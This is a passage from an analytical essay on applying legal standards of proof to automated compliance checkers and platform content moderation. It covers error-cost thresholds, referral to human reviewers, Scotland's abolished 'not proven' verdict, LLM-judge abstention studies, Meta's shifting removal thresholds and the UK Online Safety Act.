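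Cheng includes those cases, but he argues that a civil court should compare the plaintiff's story with each rival story separately, as in the theory of relative plausibility, instead of with all of them combined. In his example, a plaintiff says that the defendant was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. The defendant denies speeding and says the neck injury is older. The two elements, taken here to be independent with a probability of 0.6 each, allow four possible stories.

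| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| He was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 |
| He was speeding but the injury is older | 0.24 |
| He was not speeding but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 |
| He was not speeding and the injury is older | 0.16 |

The plaintiff's story is the most probable of the four, so she wins. When the elements are independent and each is more likely than not, her story is always the most probable, so testing each element separately gives the same result as testing the whole claim. If speeding were the only issue, the comparison would be 0.6 against 0.4, which is the ordinary test.

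One objection is that the probabilities of the three stories in which the plaintiff should lose add up to 0.64. Cheng lets a defendant combine possibilities within one element, so "I was not speeding" covers every speed below the limit. He does not let the defendant combine them across elements, as in "either I was not speeding or the injury is older". Schwartz and Sober reply that the law does allow this, because defeating any one element is enough. They also describe a defendant who contests only one element. If the driver says only that he was not speeding, his story has a probability of 0.4, which is higher than the plaintiff's 0.36. Cheng would split the driver's story into two, with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.16, and the plaintiff would win.

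The two tests can also disagree when elements are dependent. Suppose each of two elements has a probability of 0.6, but the probability that both are true is only 0.2. The probability that only the first is true is then 0.4, as is the probability that only the second is true. The plaintiff has proved each element, but her story that both are true is half as probable as either rival.

Cheng adds a second step, in which the court starts with both stories equally probable and asks which one makes the evidence more likely. This explains why the blue bus company is not held liable, since its market share is the same in either story. But a court that always starts from equal odds ignores base rates, so it may rule against a defendant who is probably not liable.

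Cheng presents this mainly as an explanation of what courts do. He admits that comparing separate stories is "almost certainly suboptimal" if trials are meant to maximize social welfare, and defends it by assuming that courts want a single account of what happened. A marketplace that sets thresholds by the harm of each error is trying to maximize welfare, so it should use the probability that all elements of the violation are met together.

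### When one breach is enough

Compliance rules often have the opposite structure. Suppose a food supplement must meet 20 labeling requirements, such as listing its ingredients, allergens and daily dose. A listing complies only if it meets all of them, so a single breach makes it a violation. The checker gives each requirement a 0.97 probability of being met. If the requirements are independent, the probability of full compliance is

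0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54.

The probability of at least one breach is therefore 0.46, although no particular breach is more than 3% likely.

Suppose that passing a faulty listing does three units of harm and blocking a good one does one. Blocking then does less expected harm when the probability of a breach is above 0.25. If the marketplace applies this threshold to each of the twenty requirements separately, it passes the listing, because each probability is 0.03. If it applies the threshold to the whole rule, it blocks the listing, because the probability of at least one breach is 0.46. Among 1,000 such listings, about 456 contain a breach and 544 are good. Passing all 1,000 does about 1,368 units of harm, while blocking them all does about 544.

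Testing each element separately helps whichever side claims that all of them are true. Under the medicine rule, that side is the marketplace, which claims that both elements of the violation are present. Under the labeling rule, it is the seller, who claims that the label meets all 20 requirements.

Comparing individual stories gives an even more lenient result. Full compliance is about 32 times as probable as the story that the seller met every requirement except, say, the one on allergens. The ratio would still be about 32 with 200 requirements, even though the probability of full compliance would then be about 0.2%. Cheng accepts a similar result in law. In his account, a plaintiff who sues for both breach of contract and a tort can't win by showing only that one or the other probably occurred. He quotes Ariel Porat and Eric Posner, who disagree. They argue that an act may not clearly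 be one particular wrong but may clearly be one of two, and that the victim should then be entitled to a remedy.

A seller could also fairly complain about being told that a label probably breaks one of 20 requirements when nobody can say which. As with the phone charger, the marketplace could take a precaution, such as delaying the listing, based on the probability that the label breaks at least one requirement, and record a violation only when a particular breach meets the standard of proof.

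### Correlated breaches and errors

The figure of 0.46 assumes that the 20 possible breaches are independent. They may not be, because a careless seller often makes several mistakes, and a checker that misreads a blurred photograph may misjudge everything printed on it. In the table, the probability of each breach stays at 3% and only the relationship between breaches changes.

| Relationship between the breaches | Full compliance | At least one breach | Verdict at 0.25 |
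|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 occur together or not at all | 0.97 | 0.03 | Pass |
| A shared cause accounts for two thirds of the risk | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pass |
| Independent | 0.54 | 0.46 | Block |
| Never more than one at a time | 0.40 | 0.60 | Block |

In the second row, there is a 2% chance that the seller has uploaded a different product's label, which breaks all 20 requirements. Otherwise the breaches are independent, each with a probability of about 1%. The scores for the individual requirements are the same in every row, so the marketplace can't tell from them which verdict is right.

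The marketplace can estimate the probability of full compliance by having people check a sample of listings with similar scores against all 20 requirements. If 80% comply fully, it should use 0.80 instead of multiplying the scores. The same check reveals small errors in the scores, which multiplication magnifies. For 20 independent requirements, the probability of full compliance is 0.82 if the true probability of meeting each one is 0.99, but 0.36 if it is 0.95.

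False flags also accumulate across requirements. Suppose the checker tests each of 20 requirements separately, and each test wrongly flags 5% of the listings that meet its requirement. If the errors are independent, at least one test will flag 64% of fully compliant listings. Limiting each test's false-flag rate to 0.25% would keep the total at or below 5%, even if the errors are not independent, but the checker would miss more real breaches.

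### What the designer has to specify

A threshold of 0.25 is incomplete until the designer says whether it applies to each requirement or to the whole rule. The designer must also write down how the elements combine, including any exceptions. In "No unlicensed seller may list a medicine, except a herbal tea", the exception adds a third element to the violation, and someone must decide which side has to prove it.

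If the threshold applies to each requirement separately, how a rule is drafted affects the verdict. Suppose one requirement covers both ingredients and allergens and has a 0.06 probability of a breach. With a threshold of 0.05, the checker flags it. If an editor splits it into two independent requirements, each with a 0.03 probability of a breach, the checker flags neither, although the label and the evidence are unchanged and the probability of a breach of the whole rule is still about 0.06.

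The right level also depends on what the marketplace can do about a breach. If it can ask the seller to correct the dose without touching the rest of the listing, it can set a separate threshold for that requirement, based on the harm a wrong verdict would do. As long as the harms add up, it doesn't need to know how the breaches are related. If it can only block the whole listing, it needs a combined figure. The probability of at least one breach is enough only when all breaches do similar harm. A missing allergen warning, unlike a missing postal code, can kill someone, so the designer would have to weight the possible breaches by their harm before comparing the harm of wrongly allowing the listing with that of wrongly blocking it.

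## Third verdicts, staged standards and referral to a person

Unlike a court, an automated checker can abstain and send a doubtful listing to a person. Whether it should do so depends on what a review costs and on the mistakes the review would prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out the best use of this option for pattern-recognition machines in 1970. The derivation adds a third choice to Kaplan's comparison of expected costs. Suppose that a review costs C(review) and that the reviewer always gets the right answer. Flagging an item is at least as good as referring it when

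(1 − p) × C(false flag) ≤ C(review), or p ≥ 1 − C(review) / C(false flag).

Passing the item is at least as good as referring it when

p × C(false pass) ≤ C(review), or p ≤ C(review) / C(false pass).

The checker refers everything in between.

Suppose that wrongly removing a listing does 10 units of harm, leaving a forbidden health claim online does 40, and a review by a person takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. Without reviewers, the checker's threshold for flagging a listing is a 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2, probability that it contains a forbidden claim. With reviewers, the checker passes listings with a probability up to 0.025, flags those from 0.9 and refers the rest.

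| p | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of passing | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 1 | Pass |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.8 (the herbal tea) | 2 | 32 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 38 | 1 | Flag |

A review is the best option for the tea listing, and automatic removal is much better than leaving it up. The 0.9 cutoff for automatic removal depends only on the losses assigned to a false flag and a review. It is close to the average American judge's figure for reasonable doubt but was not derived from it. Reducing the loss from a review raises the cutoff. If that loss were 0.1 units, the checker would need a 0.99 probability of a violation to remove a listing without review.

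Reviews can also be too expensive to use at all. A review saves the most at p = 0.2, where flagging and passing both have an expected cost of 8, so a marketplace that pays more than 8 for a review should refer nothing. In general, referral makes sense for some items only if

C(review) < C(false flag) × C(false pass) / [C(false flag) + C(false pass)].

When the two errors are equally costly, a review must cost less than half as much as an error.

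### Reviewers who make mistakes and queues that fill up

Suppose the reviewer gets one listing in ten wrong, whether or not the listing complied. Referring a listing then costs 1 for the review, plus a tenth of the harm of each possible mistake:

1 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.1 × p × 40 = 2 + 3p.

The referral band shrinks from 0.025–0.9 to about 0.05–0.62, and the checker should now remove the tea listing without a review. If the reviewer said the listing complied, the probability of a violation would fall from 0.8 to 0.31 (assuming the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's). That is still above 0.2, so the marketplace should remove the listing whatever the reviewer says.

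Reviewers probably make more mistakes on referred listings than on ordinary ones, because the checker decides the easy listings. With these costs, the referral band disappears when reviewers are wrong about 44% of the time, so a marketplace should measure their error rate on the listings they actually receive. It should also tell reviewers to use a threshold of 0.2 when they remain unsure after reading everything. Telling them to remove a listing only when they are certain would discard the marketplace's own comparison of the two harms.

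If more listings fall in the band than the staff can read, each review uses the reviewer's time and also takes a place that another listing needs. The marketplace can account for this by raising the assumed cost of a review until the number of referrals matches the staff's capacity. At an assumed cost of 5, the band runs from 0.125 to 0.5. This reserves the reviewers for listings near 0.2, where a review prevents the most harm. Sorting the queue by closeness to 0.5, a common measure of uncertainty, would give priority to listings where a review prevents less harm.

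A referred listing must also be either up or down while it waits, so a system that abstains still needs a default. If both harms grow at the same rate during the wait, the ordinary threshold applies. The tea listing then comes down until somebody has read it, and a listing at 0.1 stays up.

### Stops, arrests and convictions

Criminal procedure also has intermediate steps before conviction. Police can stop someone on reasonable suspicion and arrest them on probable cause, which judges put at about one half on average. Ross notes that police in the United Kingdom need "reasonable grounds for suspicion" to stop and search someone, a standard nobody would accept for sending people to prison. A weak standard is tolerable for a stop because the stop is short and may produce evidence that settles the matter.

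A marketplace can match its responses to the probability of a violation in the same way. The harms in this table are invented, except for the 10 and 40 used above.

| Response | Harm if the listing complied | Harm if it broke the rule | Best when p is | Legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 0 | 40 | below 0.005 | No action |
| Log it and check again in a week | 0.1 | 20 | 0.005 to 0.05 | Stop |
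| Hold it until the seller replies | 1 | 2 | 0.05 to 0.82 | Arrest |
| Remove it and record a violation | 10 | 0 | above 0.82 | Conviction |

Each cutoff comes from Kaplan's formula, applied to the difference in harm between one response and the next. Removing a listing instead of holding it does 9 more units of harm if the listing complied and prevents 2 if it broke the rule, so the cutoff is 9 / (9 + 2), or 0.82. The tea listing, at 0.8, is below that cutoff and goes on hold. The lower cutoffs are far below any the police could use, because an entry in a log or a short delay harms a seller much less than a stop or an arrest harms a person.

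The hold is useful because it avoids most of both harms, which a smaller penalty would not do. Ross raises, but does not defend, the possibility of punishing people less when the court is less sure of their guilt. If the marketplace hid the tea listing from half its buyers, this would do 5 units of harm if the listing complied and 20 if it broke the rule. The expected harm would always be midway between that of removing the listing and that of leaving it up, so one of those options would be at least as good.

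Staged standards have two weaknesses that a marketplace should guard against. A hold that lasts until the selling season is over has the same effect as a removal but requires less proof, so holds need a time limit. Early suspicion can also be mistaken for evidence. American judges tell jurors that a criminal charge is not evidence of guilt, and similarly a listing should not be rated more suspect this week just because the checker flagged it last week.

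### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

For several hundred years, Scottish criminal courts could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". As Ross explains, the accused went free after "not proven", just as after "not guilty". The two acquittals differed mainly in what they conveyed to the public about the evidence. A "not proven" verdict ended the case, whereas a checker's referral passes it to someone else.

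Ross sees a good argument for giving the public that information. Because an ordinary acquittal also covers people who are probably guilty, an innocent person can't clear their name with it, and neighbors and employers don't know whether to worry. A third verdict makes both acquittals more informative, because a court that acquits must choose between "not guilty" and "not proven".

Other legal systems have attached consequences to such verdicts. Israeli courts can acquit "on the basis of doubt", which may reduce the person's right to compensation for imprisonment. Until late in the twentieth century, Italy had a third verdict that could lead to an official record and surveillance. Medieval European courts went further and imposed reduced punishments, which could include exile, when the proof was only intermediate.

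Some critics consider a third verdict a refusal to decide. Ross replies that uncertainty can be the correct final answer. Someone asked whether a fair coin will land heads can only say that they don't know, and more investigation wouldn't help. He takes more seriously the worry that jurors use the verdict as a compromise to avoid a hard discussion. Studies suggest that the verdict makes juries less likely to convict, which protects innocent defendants but also frees guilty ones. Rape Crisis Scotland, which campaigned for abolition, pointed out that "not proven" made up 44% of acquittals in rape cases, compared with 20% for other crimes.

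The not proven verdict also had no clear meaning, and Scottish judges did not tell juries when to use it. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance says it had no statutory definition, denied complainers closure and could leave a lingering stigma on the accused.

The Scottish Parliament abolished the not proven verdict in the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which it passed on 17 September 2025. The vote was 71 to 46 with one abstention, according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*. The change took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers all jury trials in which the clerk had not read out the charges by that date, and all non-jury trials in which no witness had taken the oath by then.

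At the same time, Parliament raised the majority needed for a conviction from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. Under *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), the part of the Act that made both changes, a jury without that majority must return "not guilty". A jury that favors conviction by nine to six therefore acquits, where before 2026 it would have convicted. In *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), the Law Society of Scotland says it had wanted to keep the not proven verdict as a safeguard against miscarriages of justice. It considers the new majority a response to its concerns, but notes that England and Wales require a unanimous or nearly unanimous jury.

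A marketplace would be copying "not proven" if it left the tea listing up with a public note that the checker had doubts. The seller would lose sales with no finding to appeal against. Ross also describes a "conditional acquittal", discussed by Federico Picinali, which would bring a harsher punishment if the person were later convicted of something else. The marketplace equivalent would be a warning for an unproven violation that counts against the seller if a later violation is proven. A referral avoids both problems if buyers see no label and the reviewer has to reach an ordinary verdict.

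### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A checker needs reliable probabilities to decide what to refer. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to supply them. A language model decides whether a text or video breaks a moderation rule, or answers that the evidence is inconclusive or that the rule doesn't settle the case. The second model then estimates the probability that this answer is correct, using the probabilities the language model gave to the possible answers, the confidence it stated and any "inconclusive" answer. The system accepts answers whose estimated probability is above a cutoff and refers the rest to people.

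Bachar and colleagues tested their system on about 900 moderation decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 150 of which were wrong. It referred 148 decisions to a person. The cheapest of the simple methods they compared it with, which uses the gap between the two most probable answers, referred 331. They report total costs of $38 for their system, $132 for the simple method and $127 for accepting every answer.

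Those savings are overstated because the cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds a cost for every error the system misses and subtracts the same amount for every error it catches. The published accuracy scores imply that the new system caught 105 of the 150 errors and referred 43 correct answers. The study sets the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of an error. If each error counts once, the 148 reviews and 45 missed errors together cost as much as 140 errors. Accepting every answer costs as much as 150, so the saving is about 7%. The simple method costs as much as 245 errors, which is worse than having no reviewers.

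A review at that price is hard to justify in any case. False flags and false passes have the same cost in the study, so by Chow's rule a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than half as much as an error. If a yes-or-no answer is 64% likely to be wrong, reversing it would be cheaper than paying someone to check it.

The system is best at choosing which answers to refer to a person. About 71% of the answers it referred were wrong, compared with 35% for the simple method, and this would save a lot of money if reviews were cheaper or errors more serious. The gains were smaller on a set of videos in 12 languages, and some models showed none. The study assumes that reviewers catch every error referred to them.

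The two "inconclusive" answers may be useful to a marketplace even without the cost model. If a photograph is missing or blurred, an experienced reviewer can look into it. If the rule is unclear, as "no listing may mislead" often is, the listing should go to the people who write the rules, because otherwise reviewers will keep answering the same question differently.

### Limiting errors among the verdicts a judge gives

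A checker can look for more evidence before calling on a person, which directly addresses the concern about the weight of evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a language-model judge that does this when deciding whether answers to factual questions are correct. If the judge is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the judge is still not confident enough, it abstains.

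The designer chooses a limit, α, on the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. The system then looks for two confidence cutoffs, one for each attempt, using questions with known answers. If the judge gives m verdicts on these questions and w of them are wrong, a pair of cutoffs is acceptable when

P(w or fewer errors in m verdicts, if the true error rate is α) ≤ 0.05.

For a 5% limit, 59 verdicts with no mistakes are enough, or 93 with one. Among the acceptable pairs, the system picks the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts.

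Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four collections. When up to 20% of verdicts were allowed to be wrong, one judge gave verdicts on 82% of the answers in the Natural Questions collection with searching, compared with 7% without it. But with a 5% limit, no judge gave verdicts on more than 2% of the answers in the two hardest collections. The design sends the remaining answers to human reviewers, but the study did not include any.

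Average error rates stayed within the limits, even when the researchers repeated the searches on two of the collections three months later and got many different pages. The mathematical guarantee covers only a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but the system tries many pairs and keeps the best, so Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that corrects for this selection. The designer must also recalibrate after changing the judge or the task. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the answer key, and in the main tests another language model decided which answers matched it.

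A checker can also meet an error limit without finding any of the clauses it is meant to find, if those clauses are rare. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) sorted contract clauses into two automatic zones and a zone for human review, allowing at most 2% errors among the automatic verdicts. Only about 0.6% of the clauses were of the kind the checker had to find, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 99.4% of the time and stay within the limit.

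One version of the system decided 98.6% of the test clauses automatically and got 1.15% of them wrong. Applying a single threshold to every clause, with no human review, gave a lower error rate of 0.90%. Atri trained a second version to give much more weight to the rare clauses. It made no errors in its automatic verdicts on the data used to set the zones, but it got 3.18% wrong on the test data, which exceeded the limit.

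The second version's underlying classifier may still be the better checker. Without a review zone, it found 97.5% of the rare clauses, while the first version's classifier found 20%. Among 10,000 clauses, the second classifier would miss one or two rare ones and wrongly flag about 280 others. If a missed clause does ten times the harm of a false flag, the total harm equals that of about 293 false flags, compared with 600 for always answering "no". A limit on the overall error rate would still favor the useless program that always answers "no", because it counts both kinds of error equally.

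### Why a limit on average error is not a standard of proof

An acceptable average error rate can still include individual verdicts that are quite likely to be wrong. Suppose a marketplace promises that at most 5% of its automatic removals will be mistaken. It could remove 900 listings with a 1% chance of error each and 100 with a 41% chance each. It would expect 9 mistakes in the first group and 41 in the second, or 50 in 1,000, which meets the 5% limit. Yet 100 sellers would lose their listings when the probability of a violation was only 0.59. Requiring a probability of at least 0.95 for each removal would prevent this and, if the scores are calibrated, would also keep the expected error rate at or below 5%.

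A system that gives as many verdicts as its error limit allows makes this problem worse, because making few errors on easy cases leaves room for more errors on hard ones. In results from Badshah and colleagues on one collection of trivia questions, raising the limit from 10% to 15% let a judge give verdicts on 91% of the answers instead of 63%, while its error rate rose from 8% to 14%. For every 100 answers, that means 28 more verdicts and about 8 more mistakes. The number of added mistakes was more than a quarter of the number of added verdicts, although the judge's overall error rate stayed within the limit.

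A large number of correct passes can hide bad flags in the same way. Suppose a checker correctly passes 9,900 listings and flags 100, half of them wrongly. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, but each of the 100 flagged sellers lost a listing on a verdict that had only a 50% chance of being right.

An average limit is still useful as a check on the whole system, especially when nobody trusts the individual scores. To find out whether the checker also meets a threshold of 0.9, the marketplace has to look at the listings closest to it, for example by having people label a few hundred that scored between 0.90 and 0.92 without seeing the scores. If only 70% are violations, the checker is removing those listings on weaker proof than the marketplace promised, even if its average is good.

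## Standards of proof in automated content moderation

People posted hundreds of billions of items on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram between July and September 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted. That came to more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Since nobody knows in advance which removals are mistaken, finding these errors through five-minute hearings would require reviewers to hear about half a billion cases, enough to occupy some 80,000 people full time for the quarter.

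### Choosing which errors to prefer

Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that mistakes are unavoidable at this scale, so platforms and regulators should decide openly how many they will accept and which kind they prefer. Her example is Facebook, which banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020 to stop profiteering. Its automated systems hindered volunteers sewing masks for medical staff, while scammers' advertisements kept running. Raising or lowering the systems' confidence threshold would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

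Douek calls the older approach "posts-as-trumps". It treats the speech interest in each post as a right that outranks other interests, and the moderator's job is to classify the post correctly, much as a judge would. She argues that platforms have already replaced it with two other principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing speech against interests such as safety and privacy, and requiring stronger reasons for greater restrictions. Probability means writing rules with the expectation that some enforcement decisions will be wrong. During the pandemic, for example, platforms removed misinformation aggressively although they expected more mistakes than usual, because they thought that doing nothing would be worse. Justice Harlan compared wrongful convictions with wrongful acquittals in the same way in *Winship*. Douek adds that platforms must be candid about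 their error rates, because the public can't judge how they trade off errors without knowing how often each kind occurs.

Courts, however, choose a standard of proof for a whole class of cases and then give each defendant a hearing under it. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) responds to a later article in which Douek called the focus on individual posts misguided. Klonick argues that individual decisions are essential parts of any moderation system, and that setting individual decisions against systems endangers procedural protections that users' advocates fought hard to win.

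A low average error rate also does not help someone whose own post should have stayed up. *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a December 2023 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, shows how a system-wide correction can miss one person. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, Meta removed all videos of the moment when attackers seized identifiable hostages. Families then began sharing such videos to draw attention to the hostages, and on 16 November Meta began allowing all users to post them with a warning screen. The change applied only to posts made after that date, so a video that one user had posted in mid-October, urging people to understand what had happened, stayed down until the Board selected the user's appeal.

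No choice of threshold would have kept that post up under the rule as it then stood, because software had matched the video to footage that Meta had banned and the post did break the rule. The rule needed an exception. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) explain that judging individual cases after the conduct gives people a chance to see that a rule covers too much, or that they no longer believe in it. They imagine a button that prevents every assault. Because Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, the button would also prevent friendly pats on the back. Chiao and Harel conclude that automatic prevention suits narrowly defined, high-stakes acts under stable and widely accepted rules.

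Douek's argument therefore supports setting thresholds for whole classes of posts, but not denying affected users a reason or an appeal. A platform can't hold half a billion hearings before it acts, but it can tell each user which words or images broke which rule and then hear appeals from the much smaller number who object.

### Meta's lower thresholds in October 2023

According to the Oversight Board, Meta also lowered the confidence that its classifiers, the programs that score posts, needed after the attack before removing content from Israel and Gaza as hate speech, incitement or bullying. Meta called the change temporary but had not reversed it by 11 December.

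The Board gave no figures, but the Wall Street Journal obtained some on a related measure, hiding comments, for its story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren cited them in a letter to Meta that December.

| Where and when | Threshold for hiding a comment | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | 80% | 4:1 |
| Much of the Middle East, after 7 October | 40% | 2:3 |
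| Palestinian territories, soon afterwards | 25% | 1:3 |

In about two weeks, at least in the Palestinian territories, Meta went from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as harmful as a missed violation to treating it as a third as harmful. The last change lowered the threshold for hiding a comment from 40% to 25%. If the scores were calibrated, most of the additional comments hidden broke no rule.

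Changes in the harms could justify some of this. An inflammatory comment may be more likely to lead to violence during a war, so a false pass is more harmful. But a false flag is also more harmful, because people need to tell others what is happening to them. As Kaplow observed about criminal trials, the threshold should move only if one harm grows faster than the other.

Meta gave a different reason for the 25% threshold. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a spokesperson told the Journal that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules. That is a claim about the base rate, which affects p rather than p*. It could still justify the lower cutoff if the classifier's scores did not yet reflect the higher rate. If the odds of a violation in the Palestinian territories were twice what the classifier assumed, a score of 25% would correspond to a true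 probability of 40%, and Meta would have applied the same standard there as in the rest of the region. People could have checked this by labeling a sample of comments with scores near 25%.

The Journal also reported that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian Arabic dialect, so the threshold may have been lowest where the scores were least reliable. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries in which it believed Meta had censored users, but warned that the cases were not necessarily representative. They show that people experienced removals as a pattern, though they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

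Meta reduced the harm of some mistakes by withholding the "strikes" that can lead to a suspended account when it automatically removed copies of banned videos. The Board approved of withholding them. Under Kaplan's formula, a milder consequence for the user is a good reason to accept a lower threshold.

### Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company's filters removed too much permissible content and that Meta would require much higher confidence before removing anything. It would keep scanning for illegal and severe violations, but wait for someone to report milder ones. He called this a tradeoff and accepted that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

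Meta did not publish its thresholds, so outsiders can infer the direction of the change but not its size. A move from 80% to 95%, for example, would imply that Meta now treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, up from 4 times. But Meta could also have raised the threshold without changing that ratio, if its scores were too high. If only 65% of the posts that scored 80% had broken a rule, Meta would have needed a higher cutoff just to apply its old standard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives this explanation some support, because it estimates that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 were mistaken. But the decision to treat severe and mild violations differently reflects a judgment about harm, since a missed threat is worse than a missed insult.

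Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By August it had cut them by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of the improvement came from turning off faulty systems and giving other systems more information, which can reduce both kinds of error.

A drop in mistakes can also hide a large drop in correct removals. Suppose that 15 of every 100 removals were mistaken before the change and 9 of every 100 afterwards. To make 75% fewer mistakes, the platform would have to cut its removals from 100 to about 42, which would reduce correct removals from 85 to about 38. These are not Meta's figures, but Meta did report acting on less content in a range of policy areas. A writer at Social Media Today complained that the company was letting through content it could detect and presenting this as a success.

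The best evidence on false passes is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of a platform's views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence has stayed roughly level for most kinds of violation, with the main exception of violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
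| Spring 2025 | higher | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in eighteen months. Meta attributes part of the rise to its new policy, but nobody outside the company knows how much, because the method of measurement also changed.

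Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals (the share that were correct) at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Precision is an average, so Meta may have removed many individual posts on much weaker evidence. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on, so the estimate doesn't cover violations it missed. Precision also can't be combined with prevalence to give an error ratio, because precision counts posts and prevalence counts views.

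The number of errors can also change without anyone changing the threshold. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false flags in late 2025.

### The UK Online Safety Act

Meta can change most of its thresholds at will, but the UK Parliament has set a standard for deciding whether a post is illegal. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that all elements of an offense are present, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defense would succeed. The test covers both automated and human judgments, which must take into account all relevant information reasonably available to the platform.

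The Act does not give a percentage for this phrase. The *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, confirms that the standard is lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Ofcom consulted on changes in March and April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications closes consultation on Draft Updated Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, 2026) and published the current version on 25 June. The statutory test remains the same.

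A lower standard of proof for removing a post than for convicting its author is easy to defend. Ofcom explains that a judgment of illegality has no criminal implications for the user, who loses a post and not their liberty. If "reasonable grounds" meant a probability of about 50%, a wrongful removal would count as no worse than a missed offense, whereas American judges' average figure for reasonable doubt implies that a wrongful conviction is about nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The formula for setting a threshold from the relative harm of the two errors supports some gap of this kind. Critics object that a platform may have to treat a post as a crime on evidence that could never convict its author, and the law firm Bristows, in *The Safety Net Illegal Harms* (2025), expects that the lower threshold may bring a broader range of content under moderation.

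A single standard for every offense is harder to defend. The Act covers child sexual abuse material, fraud and the use of words likely to cause alarm or distress, and a missed case does far more harm in some of these categories than in others. The evidence also varies. Almost all the priority offenses depend on the user's state of mind. Ofcom acknowledges that moderators will sometimes be unable to reach a firm conclusion about it, and that the same threatening words may be a crime or a joke between friends.

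Ofcom's guidance also raises the conjunction problem. Its flow chart has separate questions for conduct, state of mind and possible defenses. Suppose, for illustration, that "reasonable grounds" means a probability of at least 0.5. A post has a 0.7 probability of meeting the conduct element and, if it does, a 0.7 probability of meeting the mental element. If both are present, there is a 0.4 probability of a valid defense. Each answer on the chart favors removal, yet the probability of an offense is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.29. The Act's phrase "all elements" would also permit a single test of the whole offense, which this post would fail.

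The Act sets the standard of evidence at which a platform must remove a post, but the platform may remove posts on even weaker evidence. Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill* (2023), which predates the Act, compares the consequences of removing too little and too much. A platform that fails in its duties risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, while a user whose lawful post it blocks has little redress and no right to compensation. A company that counts only its own costs would therefore set a very low threshold for removal. Ofcom also lets platforms use their own terms to ban more than the law does, and a platform that does so need not judge whether a post is illegal.

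The law itself is sometimes uncertain. Supporting a banned organization can be an offense, and the UK government banned the protest group Palestine Action. After a court found the ban unlawful, Open Rights Group complained in its *Letter to Ofcom following unlawful ban ruling* (2026) that platforms were removing or hiding more and more posts in solidarity with Palestinians. The letter is an advocacy group's account and doesn't measure errors, but it shows that a checker can read a post perfectly and still misjudge whether it is illegal if the legal position changes.

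### Reporting users to the police

Under Ofcom's guidance, a platform has no duty to report illegal content to the police, except for child sexual exploitation and abuse. Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of this kind to the American clearing house for them in the last quarter of 2025. Most concerned images or videos, where sharing the material is itself the offense. Reports about possible violence are much rarer, and they are more difficult because the company has to predict what someone will do.

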